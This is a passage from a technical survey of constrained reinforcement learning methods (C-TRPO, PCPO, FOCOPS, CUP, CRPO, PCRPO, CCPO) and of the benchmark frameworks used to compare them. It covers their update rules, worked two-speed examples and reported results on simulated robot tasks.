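The barrier the algorithm uses is also weaker than the exact one, which puts the limit at an infinite distance. With $\phi(m) = m\log m$, the barrier term at the limit is only $\beta m$, so a policy with little slack can go right up to the limit. The quadratic approximation can even step over it. From $p = 0.19$, the proposed step leads to 0.204, though the line search shortens this step if the cost estimate is accurate. A logarithmic barrier, $\phi(m) = -\log m$, would restrict the step more, moving from 0.18 only to 0.183, but $m\log m$ performed better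 in experiments.

### How much safer C-TRPO is

The table gives return, final cost and cost regret for CPO, C-TRPO and the penalty method P3O. The first four tasks have speed limits.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 / 25.1 / 1,324 | 3,099 / 18.8 / 244 | 3,123 / 21.2 / 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,824 / 23.1 / 1,142 | 2,834 / 20.0 / 105 | 3,020 / 27.0 / 228 |
| Hopper | 1,696 / 25.7 / 3,568 | 1,669 / 20.4 / 1,056 | 1,634 / 14.6 / 14 |
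| Humanoid | 5,570 / 16.2 / 117 | 5,513 / 12.2 / 186 | 5,492 / 4.2 / 0 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2,247 | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1,466 | 0.9 / 13.1 / 1,368 |
| PointGoal | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2,532 | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2,460 | 5.7 / 17.1 / 1,215 |
| CarButton | 1.1 / 33.5 / 6,067 | 1.0 / 36.8 / 6,300 | 0.2 / 40.9 / 12,134 |
| PointPush | 0.7 / 28.9 / 2,701 | 0.9 / 27.1 / 2,626 | 0.7 / 14.1 / 832 |

C-TRPO's return was close to CPO's throughout. It reduced cost regret by 70% to 91% compared with CPO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. On PointGoal, CarButton and PointPush, the regret was about the same, and both methods ended with a cost above 25. A likely reason is again that training can start within the cost limit on the speed-limit tasks. An untrained robot among hazards often starts outside it, where C-TRPO takes the same recovery steps as CPO.

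Only the idealised version of C-TRPO fits the abstract's description, "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training", since the measured regret was above zero on every task.

On PointGoal and RacecarCircle, P3O achieved its low regret by sacrificing reward. Milosevic and colleagues say this of P3O in general, but on Ant, Hopper and Humanoid it earned nearly the same return as C-TRPO with far fewer violations. A simple penalty may therefore be the better choice for speed limits.

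An ablation suggests that C-TRPO's lower regret comes partly from its new trust region, not only from its longer recovery phase. The experiment added that phase to CPO and removed it from C-TRPO. The phase made both methods safer, but C-TRPO without it still had lower regret than CPO with it.

Accurate cost estimates remain essential. On Ant, regret rose with the amount of noise added to the cost critic's predictions. Raising $\beta$ above 1 is not an easy remedy, as it starts to reduce the return, partly because the barrier term is itself a noisy estimate.

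*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies two other drawbacks: the TRPO-style step requires a lot of computation, and the update is defined only for feasible policies. Its method, C3PO, approximates the C-TRPO update with a penalty and ordinary PPO steps on minibatches.

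## PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP and CRPO: cheaper constrained updates

Each CPO update needs two conjugate-gradient solves and a line search. If the policy exceeds the limit, it stops learning from reward until recovery steps bring it back under. Several later methods drop parts of this procedure. PCPO replaces the recovery steps with a single projection, FOCOPS and CUP replace the matrix calculations with ordinary gradient steps, and CRPO has no multiplier.

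### PCPO: step first, then project

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) splits each update in two. As Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe it, the algorithm first takes an ordinary TRPO step and ignores the cost. If the predicted cost of the resulting policy is above the limit, it then moves to the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. With CPO's symbols $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$, the change in weights is

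$$x = \eta H^{-1}g - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\eta\, b^\top H^{-1}g + c}{b^\top L^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}.$$

The matrix $L$ defines "closest". If $L = H$, the projection changes the policy's behaviour as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. If $L$ is the identity matrix, it changes the weights as little as possible, measured by the $L^2$ norm.

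For example, suppose a network has two weights, $H$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the cost rises by 1 per unit increase in either weight. To remove an excess cost of 1, the $L^2$ projection lowers each weight by 0.5. The KL projection lowers the first weight, to which the policy is more sensitive, by only 0.2 and the second by 0.8. The KL divergence of the correction is then 0.4, compared with 0.625 for the $L^2$ projection.

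The choice of projection also affects where training ends. Under the KL projection, the policy stops changing when the reward gradient $g$ and the cost gradient $b$ are parallel, as they are at a constrained optimum. Under the $L^2$ projection, it stops when $H^{-1}g$ is parallel to $b$. Unless $g$ is also parallel to $b$, the agent could still earn more reward at that point without raising its cost. In the experiments, the $L^2$ version kept the constraint better, probably because it doesn't use $H$ to correct the cost, and a poor estimate of $H$ can spoil that correction. The KL version improved reward more steadily.

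Belouadah and colleagues describe PCPO as simplifying CPO's update, with the drawback that it enforces feasibility only after the reward step. This order does not in itself cause violations, because the agent never runs the intermediate policy, but it does shorten the step. If a policy is exactly at the limit and PCPO uses the KL projection, it moves in the same direction as CPO, but its step is $\sin\varphi$ times as long, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the reward and cost gradients (measured using $H^{-1}$). At 30 degrees, PCPO moves half as far as CPO.

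PCPO recovers from a violation much faster than CPO. In the two-speed example at $p = 0.5$, PCPO's reward step moves $p$ to 0.571 and its projection then moves it to 0.2, all in one update. CPO takes five updates to reach 0.2. That single PCPO update has a KL divergence of about 0.19, 19 times the trust region limit of 0.01. This does no harm here because the surrogate is exact, but in a longer task such a large update could take the policy well outside the region where the cost estimate is reliable.

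If a policy starts within the limit, Yang and colleagues derive the same worst-case bound on cost as CPO, assuming a closed, convex constraint set. If it starts outside the limit, they replace $\delta$ in the bound with $\delta + c^2/(2b^\top H^{-1}b)$, so the possible error grows with the violation.

The PCPO paper compares PCPO with CPO on the Gather and Circle tasks from CPO's own experiments and on two traffic tasks, with five runs each. In one traffic task the agent controls traffic lights and should not keep any light red for more than seven seconds. In the other it controls some of the cars at a bottleneck and should not slow human drivers for more than ten seconds. Across the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations than CPO and about 15% more reward. For the same reward, it had 66 times fewer violations on Point-Circle and 15 times fewer on Point-Gather.

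All methods used a trust region of 0.0001, which may explain part of this lead. With a trust region that small, CPO would need about 46 updates to go from $p = 0.5$ to the limit in the two-speed example. PCPO would still need one update, because the trust region doesn't limit its projection.

### FOCOPS: find the best policy, then fit the network

PCPO still relies on the matrix $H$. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) avoids it by solving CPO's problem without the network. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, allow any assignment of probabilities to actions, which makes the problem convex. Its solution is

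$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \nu A_c(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The letters differ from those in most Lagrangian methods: $\nu$ is the price on cost, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the KL limit. A large $\lambda$ keeps $\pi^*$ close to the current policy. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ puts all its probability on the action with the highest $A_r - \nu A_c$.

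The network usually can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly, so FOCOPS trains it to minimise $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Written out, this is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\big(A_r - \nu A_c\big)\right] - \lambda\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

This needs only ordinary minibatch gradients. The resulting update is close to PPO-Lagrangian with a fixed KL penalty instead of clipping. FOCOPS also drops any state where the policy has already moved by more than $\delta$, and ends the update when the average KL divergence exceeds $\delta$.

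In theory, each update should solve for new values of $\lambda$ and $\nu$, but this would require $Z(s)$, an integral over all actions. Zhang and colleagues instead fix $\lambda$ by a search over settings and update $\nu$ with

$$\nu \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\nu + \alpha\,(J_c - d),\ 0,\ \nu_{\max}\big).$$

The exact gradient also contains the predicted change in cost between $\pi_k$ and $\pi^*$, which FOCOPS sets to zero because the two policies are close. As a result, $\nu$ responds only to the cost of the old policy, and FOCOPS has the delay that CPO avoids by recalculating its multiplier.

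In the two-speed example, each FOCOPS update multiplies the odds of "fast" by $e^{(0.6-\nu)/\lambda}$. With exact multipliers, a policy whose probability of "fast" is $p = 0.18$ would move to 0.2 and stay there. But with $\lambda = 1.5$ (the best value in the experiments), a learning rate of 0.1 for $\nu$ and no KL cut-off, a policy that starts at $p = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0$ climbs to $p = 0.90$ by the tenth update. By then $\nu$ is approaching 0.6, but it overshoots and drives $p$ almost to zero, and the cycle continues.

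FOCOPS has the same formal bound on cost as CPO, but the bound applies to $\pi^*$ with exact multipliers and a feasible starting policy, not to the fitted network. On two of the eight test tasks, the starting policy exceeded the cost limit, and FOCOPS recovered on both because $\nu$ rose.

Zhang and colleagues tested six robots under speed limits and two on the Circle task, with ten seeds each. They set each speed-limit threshold to half the level that unconstrained PPO reached after a million steps. The table gives reward and cost for five of the eight tasks:

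| Task and limit | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 103 | 1,291 / 98.8 | 1,586 / 107.8 | 1,406 / 100.3 | 1,830 / 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 152 | 1,141 / 151.5 | 1,622 / 164.9 | 1,471 / 150.1 | 1,612 / 152.4 |
| Hopper, 83 | 1,434 / 81.3 | 750 / 87.6 | 1,167 / 80.4 | 1,953 / 81.8 |
| Humanoid, 20 | 471 / 18.9 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 4,530 / 18.6 |
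| Ant-Circle, 50 | 637 / 50.4 | 417 / 50.4 | 391 / 50.0 | 966 / 49.9 |

FOCOPS had the highest reward on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher reward but was almost 9% over the limit. FOCOPS finished just above the limit on HalfCheetah and 3% above it on Swimmer.

This is good evidence that CPO's matrix calculations are unnecessary on such tasks. It is weaker evidence about PPO-Lagrangian, whose update is similar. PPO-Lagrangian earned about a ninth of TRPO-Lagrangian's reward on Humanoid, which suggests its settings were poor there.

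FOCOPS seems fairly easy to tune. Removing the cap $\nu_{\max}$ lowered performance by 0.3% on average, and other values of $\lambda$ lowered it by 7.4%. But these tests varied only the cap and $\lambda$, and the oscillations in the two-speed example also depend on the learning rate of $\nu$.

### CUP: projection with a safety margin

Constrained update projection (CUP) combines PCPO's two steps with FOCOPS's first-order training. A different team, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), introduced it in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*. CPO's theory assumes exact advantages, so they wanted bounds for the advantage estimates that implementations use.

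Most PPO and TRPO code uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE). From the critic's one-step errors, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, it computes

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\tau)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The setting $\tau$, which the paper calls $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1. At $\tau = 0$, the estimate uses only the next reward and the critic. Larger values give more weight to recorded rewards, which reduces the effect of critic errors but adds noise.

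A CUP update has two steps:

1. Maximise the surrogate reward, computed with GAE, minus $\alpha\sqrt{\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$, where the KL divergence measures the distance from the current policy.
2. Find the policy closest to the result for which the predicted cost plus $\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$ is at most $d$.

The $\beta$ term is a safety margin that grows with the size of the update. In the two-speed example with $\beta = 0.1$, an exact projection moves $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.14, below the limit. The margin shrinks as later updates get smaller, so $p$ can approach 0.2.

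In practice, CUP approximates the projection by taking gradient steps to minimize the distance plus $\nu$ times the excess cost. It updates $\nu$ with the plain gradient rule from PPO-Lagrangian.

At $\tau = 0$, its performance bound reduces to CPO's. For any larger $\tau$, the bound contains a factor that grows with the number of possible states, so it is infinite for robots with continuous positions and speeds.

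In the theorem, the largest possible violation is also proportional to $\beta$, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the violation disappears as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ go to zero. This can't be right, because $\beta = 0$ leaves no safety margin. Suppose the cost limit is 0.2 and harm requires two risky choices in a row, each with probability 0.4, so the expected cost is 0.16. If an update raises both probabilities to 0.45, the estimate based on the old policy's states predicts a cost of exactly 0.2, which meets the limit, but the true cost is $0.45^2 = 0.2025$, which exceeds it.

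The experimental results are stronger. Yang and colleagues ran ten seeds on five robot tasks, and also reran the earlier methods. The table gives return and cost:

| Task and limit | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 103 | 1,030 / 120.8 | 91 / 174.8 | 1,663 / 101.3 | 1,744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper, 83 | 876 / 76.6 | 215 / 36.6 | 1,688 / 102.3 | 2,026 / 80.0 |
| Swimmer, 24.5 | 18.8 / 42.1 | 37.7 / 74.4 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 33.4 / 23.3 |
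| Humanoid, 20 | 327 / 26.1 | 962 / 48.7 | 543 / 20.0 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle, 50 | 238 / 43.6 | 525 / 50.8 | 713 / 47.7 | 769 / 48.2 |

Of the methods compared, which included PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, only CUP stayed within the limit on all five tasks. On each task, it also had the highest return of the methods within the limit. PCPO exceeded the limit on four tasks and earned less than a tenth of CPO's return on Ant, whereas its own paper reported a clear advantage over CPO.

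On Humanoid with the same limit, FOCOPS scored 4,530 in its own paper and 543 here, while CPO scored 3,953 in the FOCOPS paper and 327 here. The set-ups must have differed a great deal, perhaps in training length, so the absolute scores call for some caution and the ranking may depend on when training stopped.

### CRPO: reward steps and cost steps

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) has no multiplier and no projection. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, propose a simple switch with a tolerance $\eta$:

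1. Estimate the current policy's cost.
2. If it is at most $d + \eta$, take one step to increase reward, ignoring the cost.
3. Otherwise, take one step to reduce cost, ignoring the reward. If several costs are too high, pick any one of them.

Each CRPO step can be an ordinary PPO, TRPO or SAC update. CRPO switches objectives immediately, so it has no multiplier that stays high after the policy becomes safe. In the earlier PPO-Lagrangian run on the two-speed example, the lingering multiplier kept $p$ at 0 for more than 30 updates.

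To trace CRPO in the same example, take plain gradient steps with a rate of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.03. A reward step raises $p$ by 0.06 and a cost step lowers it by 0.10. From $p = 0.5$, three cost steps lead to 0.2. The policy then repeats a cycle of eight updates:

| Update | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (also the cost) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
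| Next step | reward | cost | reward | reward | cost | reward | cost | reward | reward |

Each cycle has three cost steps and five reward steps, and their ratio, 0.6, is the optimal multiplier. The two match because the steps cancel only if the number of cost steps times the cost gradient equals the number of reward steps times the reward gradient. CRPO thus weights cost against reward by how often it takes each kind of step.

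The policy never settles, so Xu and colleagues return one chosen at random from the policies at which CRPO took a reward step, rather than the last policy. In the example, these policies have an average cost of 0.18 and an average return of 0.508, close to the best feasible return of 0.52.

The tolerance also allows constraint violations of up to that size. If the learning rate were 0.01, $p$ would hover near 0.23 and stay above the limit of 0.2. The convergence theorem therefore uses a tolerance that shrinks as the planned number of updates grows.

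For problems with finitely many states and actions, the theorem says that after $T$ updates, both the shortfall in return and the violation are, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the error thus takes four times as many updates. The starting policy can be infeasible. The result assumes a softmax policy with a separate weight for every state-action pair, natural policy gradient steps of a prescribed size, and enough critic training before each step to estimate values accurately.

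This was the first proof that a method without multipliers reaches the best feasible policy at a known rate. The rate is slow. With 100 state-action pairs and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expression takes 100 million updates to fall to 1, ignoring its unknown constant.

A second theorem covers a two-layer neural network of width $m$ in which only the first layer is trained. It needs further assumptions about the distribution of states, the noise in the estimates and how well the network can represent the true values. It also adds an error of order $m^{-1/8}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving this error takes a network roughly 256 times as wide. The violation shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/T^{1/4}$ in an earlier result for a Lagrangian method. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that CRPO is faster in practice.

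Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a Lagrangian method on two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot). Each problem had two constraints, and both methods used TRPO steps and ran with ten seeds. CRPO followed the limits almost exactly and earned more reward. The Lagrangian method also ended within the limits, but it took longer and often over- or undercorrected, even with the best learning rate they found for its multiplier. CRPO worked with a wide range of tolerances. These problems are much simpler than Safety Gym, so the results show that the switch can work, but not how well it works with noisy cost estimates.

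### PCRPO: combining the gradients instead of alternating

CRPO's reward and cost steps partly undo each other when the policy is near the cost limit. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) introduces PCRPO, which uses both gradients in each update when the cost is within a band around the limit. PCRPO only reduces cost when the cost is above the band, and only increases reward when the cost is below it. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) builds on these three modes.

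Let $g_r$ be the direction that increases reward fastest and $g_c$ the direction that reduces cost fastest. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, PCRPO takes their average. If it is larger, the directions conflict, and PCRPO first removes from each the part that works against the other:

$$g_r^+ = g_r - \frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c, \qquad g_c^+ = g_c - \frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

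It then averages $g_r^+$ and $g_c^+$.

For example, let $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_c = (-1.8, 2.4)$. Their plain average is $(-0.4, 1.2)$, which lowers the reward because the cost gradient is three times as long as the reward gradient. The projected directions are $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $(0, 2.4)$, and their average, $(0.32, 1.44)$, improves both reward and cost.

The two-speed example shows the limits of this idea, because $g_r$ points towards higher $p$ and $g_c$ towards lower $p$. The angle between them is therefore 180 degrees, and both projected directions are zero, so the policy stops as soon as it enters the band. With a band from 0.1 to 0.3, it could stop at 0.12 or at 0.28, depending on where it came from. Gu and colleagues' convergence result excludes an angle of exactly 180 degrees, so it doesn't cover this example.

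This case can arise in ordinary problems. At a constrained optimum where the limit matters, the direction of more reward is always opposite to the direction of less cost, because otherwise the agent could increase reward without increasing cost. The same is true of the best policy at every other limit. In principle, PCRPO can therefore stop at any point on the return-cost frontier inside the band.

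Shrinking the band over time should solve this, and the experiments fit that explanation. On a walking robot, the cost settled at the band's boundary when the band was fixed at 20 on either side of the limit. When the band gradually shrank to zero, the cost converged to the limit and the reward remained good.

PCRPO earned more reward and incurred lower costs than CRPO on a walking task and a standing-up task, where the costs covered speed, falls and extreme joint positions. The researchers switched on the safety updates only after 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, so these runs do not test safety early in training.

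They also compared PCRPO with PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper and Ant with speed limits. PCRPO stayed safe on both robots, but CUP and PPO-Lagrangian did not, although CUP had met its limits on the same two robots in the CUP paper. PCPO was safe on Ant but earned less reward than PCRPO, and on Hopper it did worse than PCRPO on both reward and safety.

### CCPO: progress on both objectives

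PCRPO's equal weights still let the longer gradient dominate, as in the numerical example, where most of the step went into reducing cost. Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), by Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, uses the same projections but gives more weight to the direction whose original gradient is shorter:

$$x \propto \frac{\lVert g_c\rVert\,g_r^+ + \lVert g_r\rVert\,g_c^+}{\lVert g_r\rVert + \lVert g_c\rVert}.$$

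In the example this gives $(0.48, 0.96)$. Multiplying the cost by 10 would not change the direction. The "cone" is the set of combinations of $g_r^+$ and $g_c^+$ with non-negative weights. Any combination with both weights positive improves both objectives if the step is small enough.

CCPO also replaces expected cost with a measure of future risk. Each state has an unsafety score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is zero if the state meets all constraints and grows with the size of a violation. A critic then learns

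$$F(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,\big(1 - s(x)\big)\,\mathbb E\big[F(x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is the next state. If $s$ could only be 0 or 1, a certain violation 100 steps ahead would give $F = 0.37$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, and one 10 steps ahead would give 0.90. $F$ is zero only if the policy never violates a constraint from that state on. Here $g_c$ is the direction that reduces average $F$ over starting states. There is no cost limit $d$, so CCPO solves a stricter problem than the other methods.

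Hao and colleagues prove that when the gradients conflict, a single step increases return and reduces risk, as long as the step size stays within a maximum that doesn't depend on the gradients' angle or relative length. They say the guarantee for PCRPO covers only the sum of the two objectives. Their proof assumes exact gradients, smooth objectives and directions that are not exactly opposite. The improvement is proportional to $\sin^2\psi$, where $\psi$ is the angle between the directions, so at 170 degrees the factor is only 0.03.

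When the directions are almost opposite, CCPO only reduces risk. If "fast" counts as a violation in the two-speed example, CCPO pushes $p$ towards 0, where the return is 0.4. That is correct for a rule that forbids every violation, but under a limit on average cost it would leave the allowance unused.

In emergency braking tests, where the optimum can be calculated, CCPO stayed feasible from every tested state, and its return was on average 1.05% from the optimum. The other constrained methods had larger gaps or broke the constraints. On four harder control tasks with nonlinear dynamics, the researchers report low violation rates and competitive returns. Some violations are expected there because the one-step guarantee does not cover the sampled gradients and learned risk critic used in training.

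## Why safe RL frameworks use these variants as baselines

Researchers who propose a new safe RL method usually compare it with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian or CPO. One practical reason is that these algorithms come ready to run in safe RL frameworks, which are software packages that combine algorithms with simulated tasks for testing them.

### What the frameworks contain

The 2019 Safety Gym release set the pattern for these baselines with its "starter agents": PPO, TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes the constrained agents as baselines for future work to build on. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI never updated the code after its release and that it depends on an obsolete version of TensorFlow.

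*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds Safety Gym's tasks on current software. It adds more robots, speed limits and tasks for several cooperating agents, and replaces Safety Gym's rudimentary camera images with more realistic ones. Its algorithm library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms, each in its own file. They are grouped into first-order and second-order methods (the latter need TRPO's matrix $F$), and also into Lagrangian and projection methods.

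OmniSafe comes from the same university and covers more ground, including algorithms that learn only from a fixed dataset. Its groups for variants of PPO, TRPO and SAC are:

| OmniSafe's group | Algorithms | How they handle the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | PPO-, TRPO- and SAC-Lagrangian, PID, RCPO | learn a multiplier |
| Penalty function | IPO, P3O | change the objective |
| Convex optimization | CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP | change the update |
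| Primal | CRPO | change the update |
| Other formulations | Sauté, Simmer, early termination | change the problem |

How to classify these methods is partly a matter of taste. OmniSafe, for example, separates FOCOPS from PPO-Lagrangian, although their updates are nearly the same. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun et al., 2023) classifies IPO as a Lagrangian method. Its framework offers eight algorithms, all built on TRPO, and 72 combinations of robot, task and hazard.

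Bullet-Safety-Gym is smaller, with four robots and four tasks. Gronauer (2022) built it on a free physics engine because MuJoCo, the simulator Safety Gym uses, was then proprietary. The benchmark comes with results for TRPO and four constrained methods that also use trust regions.

Two newer frameworks address gaps in the older ones. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) replaces robots with nine industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants, and runs OmniSafe's algorithms on them. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moves the whole simulation onto a graphics processor, which makes more and much longer training runs practical.

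### Reasons for comparing variants of the same algorithm

If two methods share a base algorithm, a difference in their results is more likely to come from how they handle the constraint. Zhao and colleagues therefore give every method in GUARD the same TRPO base, network and training procedure.

OmniSafe's benchmark shows how a comparison across different bases can mislead. On CarGoal1, the results at a limit of 25 were:

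| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.3 | 21.7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| CPO | 25.5 | 43.3 |

CPO builds on TRPO, so it should also be compared with TRPO-Lagrangian, which had a slightly higher return than CPO at a much lower cost. Comparing CPO only with PPO-Lagrangian could wrongly suggest that using a learned multiplier halves the return.

The unconstrained parent algorithm is also a useful baseline because it shows how much reward and cost to expect when an agent ignores safety. In OmniSafe's benchmark, on the Ant robot with a speed limit, plain PPO had a return of 5,978 and a cost of 958, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3,262 and a cost of 12, so the agent clearly has to give up return to meet the limit. If plain PPO already meets the limit, the task hardly tests the constraint.

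Gronauer uses TRPO's return to estimate the highest return possible without a safety constraint. This makes scores comparable across tasks, but the estimate depends on how well TRPO was trained. An unconstrained agent can also use any safe policy, so if a constrained method gets a higher return than the unconstrained algorithm it is based on, that algorithm has learned poorly.

These variants are also easy to build. To turn a working PPO into PPO-Lagrangian, a programmer only has to add a cost critic and a multiplier. In OmniSafe, the user can turn an ordinary algorithm into its Sauté version by swapping only the adapter between the environment and the learner. Small changes leave fewer places for bugs, and developers can test the base algorithm separately against other libraries.

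Such tests don't always produce matching results. OmniSafe's developers ran plain PPO on a simulated swimmer and got a return of 113. The same algorithm scored 38 in Tianshou and 274 in Stable-Baselines3, both widely used libraries. That gap is larger than most differences between constraint methods. A baseline score from a paper that used another library is therefore of little use, and researchers should rerun the baseline in the library that contains their new method.

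Earlier results are still useful for checking a new simulator. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant speed-limit task both in CRAX and with OmniSafe. Both versions reached a return of about 3,000 with the cost oscillating around 25, which is decent evidence that CRAX behaves like the older simulator. However, the return levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million with OmniSafe.

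These reasons do not show that the baselines are good algorithms. A method can remain a standard baseline only because earlier papers used it, and new methods can easily outperform a baseline that nobody has tuned.

### Two comparisons built on TRPO

Gronauer tuned each algorithm separately on each Bullet-Safety-Gym task and averaged the results over four seeds. TRPO-Lagrangian did best on 10 of the 16 tasks. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its return was 74% to 96% of plain TRPO's, while CPO's was 33% to 72%.

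CPO still met the cost limit on 13 tasks, as many as TRPO-Lagrangian, although it had exceeded the limit in nearly every Safety Gym environment in 2019. Gronauer attributes the difference to a change in exploration. The random noise in the agent's actions shrank to zero over training, and the final tests used none. This suggests that some of CPO's violations in Safety Gym came from random actions rather than errors in the update, though the tasks and the amount of tuning also differed.

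Zhao and colleagues set the safety cost limit to zero, and no method met it. In the four settings they compared most closely, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest but lost a lot of reward on complex robots. CPO and PCPO kept more reward but exceeded the limit by more. A third group, which corrects each action before the robot executes it, worked well only on simple robots.

A cost limit of zero is unusual and puts some methods at a disadvantage. With this limit, a Lagrange multiplier can never decrease, so Lagrangian methods become increasingly cautious, and IPO's barrier is undefined for every policy. IPO had the worst reward and cost of the three methods that Zhao and colleagues class as Lagrangian. That result is weak evidence of how IPO would perform with a positive limit, and it also worsens the group's average.

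### CRAX: a much larger comparison

CRAX has eight main tasks. Three are navigation tasks for a simple Point robot (Goal, Circle and Push). In another, a two-jointed arm has to reach for a target without touching hazards. In the other four, robots have to walk under a speed limit, crouch below a low ceiling, avoid stepping into marked zones, or keep some of their legs off the ground. Each task has three difficulty levels, which makes 24 test cases.

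Tomilin and colleagues trained every method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25, while OmniSafe's benchmark uses 10 million steps and five seeds. CRAX can simulate up to about a million steps per second on one processor. The full set of experiments took two weeks, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

A method "wins" a test case if it earns the highest reward among methods whose cost is below 25.

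| Method | Wins out of 24 | Share of test cases within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| Plain PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method and the only one to meet the limit in every case at the two harder levels, but both of its wins were at the easiest level. At the hardest level of Push, where the robot has to push a block to a moving goal, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 5.8 and FOCOPS earned 40.8. Both stayed within the limit.

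By contrast, the fixed penalty kept a weight of 1 throughout. It met the limit in 88% of cases at the first level, 38% at the second and 25% at the third, as one would expect of a weight that can't adjust to the task.

FOCOPS did well on navigation but poorly on walking. On the easiest level of the task with marked zones, its reward was 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O, so some of its good safety record comes from robots that barely moved. In its original experiments, however, FOCOPS had the highest reward on a walking humanoid.

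P3O's eight wins came from a modified version of the algorithm. The published version used a constant penalty weight of 20. In CRAX, the weight starts at 0.01, grows by 10% per update while the cost exceeds the limit and shrinks by 10% otherwise, so it behaves much like a learned multiplier. Growing from 0.01 to 1 takes 49 updates with the cost above the limit.

P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it generally violated the limit most during training, perhaps because of this slow start. On the humanoid task with a speed limit, its average excess cost over the whole run was larger than the allowed cost of 25. Milosevic and colleagues, however, found no excess cost for P3O on a similar task. PID-Lagrangian violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded it, as expected from its damping.

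### How much depends on the scoring rule

Ranking methods by their number of wins can make a tiny difference in cost change the ranking a lot. At the easiest level of Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian won because FOCOPS was disqualified for exceeding the cost limit.

If the rule allowed costs up to 2% over the limit, three of the 24 winners would change. FOCOPS and CRPO would then have five wins each and PPO-Lagrangian only one. CRPO's share of cases within the limit would rise from 58% to 75%. The costs are averages over ten seeds, and a difference of 0.2 between them is mostly due to chance.

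P3O would keep its eight wins, but two of them mean little. At the hardest level of the leg-lifting task, it won with a reward of 0.1 because the other safe methods earned 0.0. Plain PPO earned 15.6 there, so none of the safe methods had learned to walk. P3O won the easiest marked-zones task by 0.5%, and plain PPO also met the limit there.

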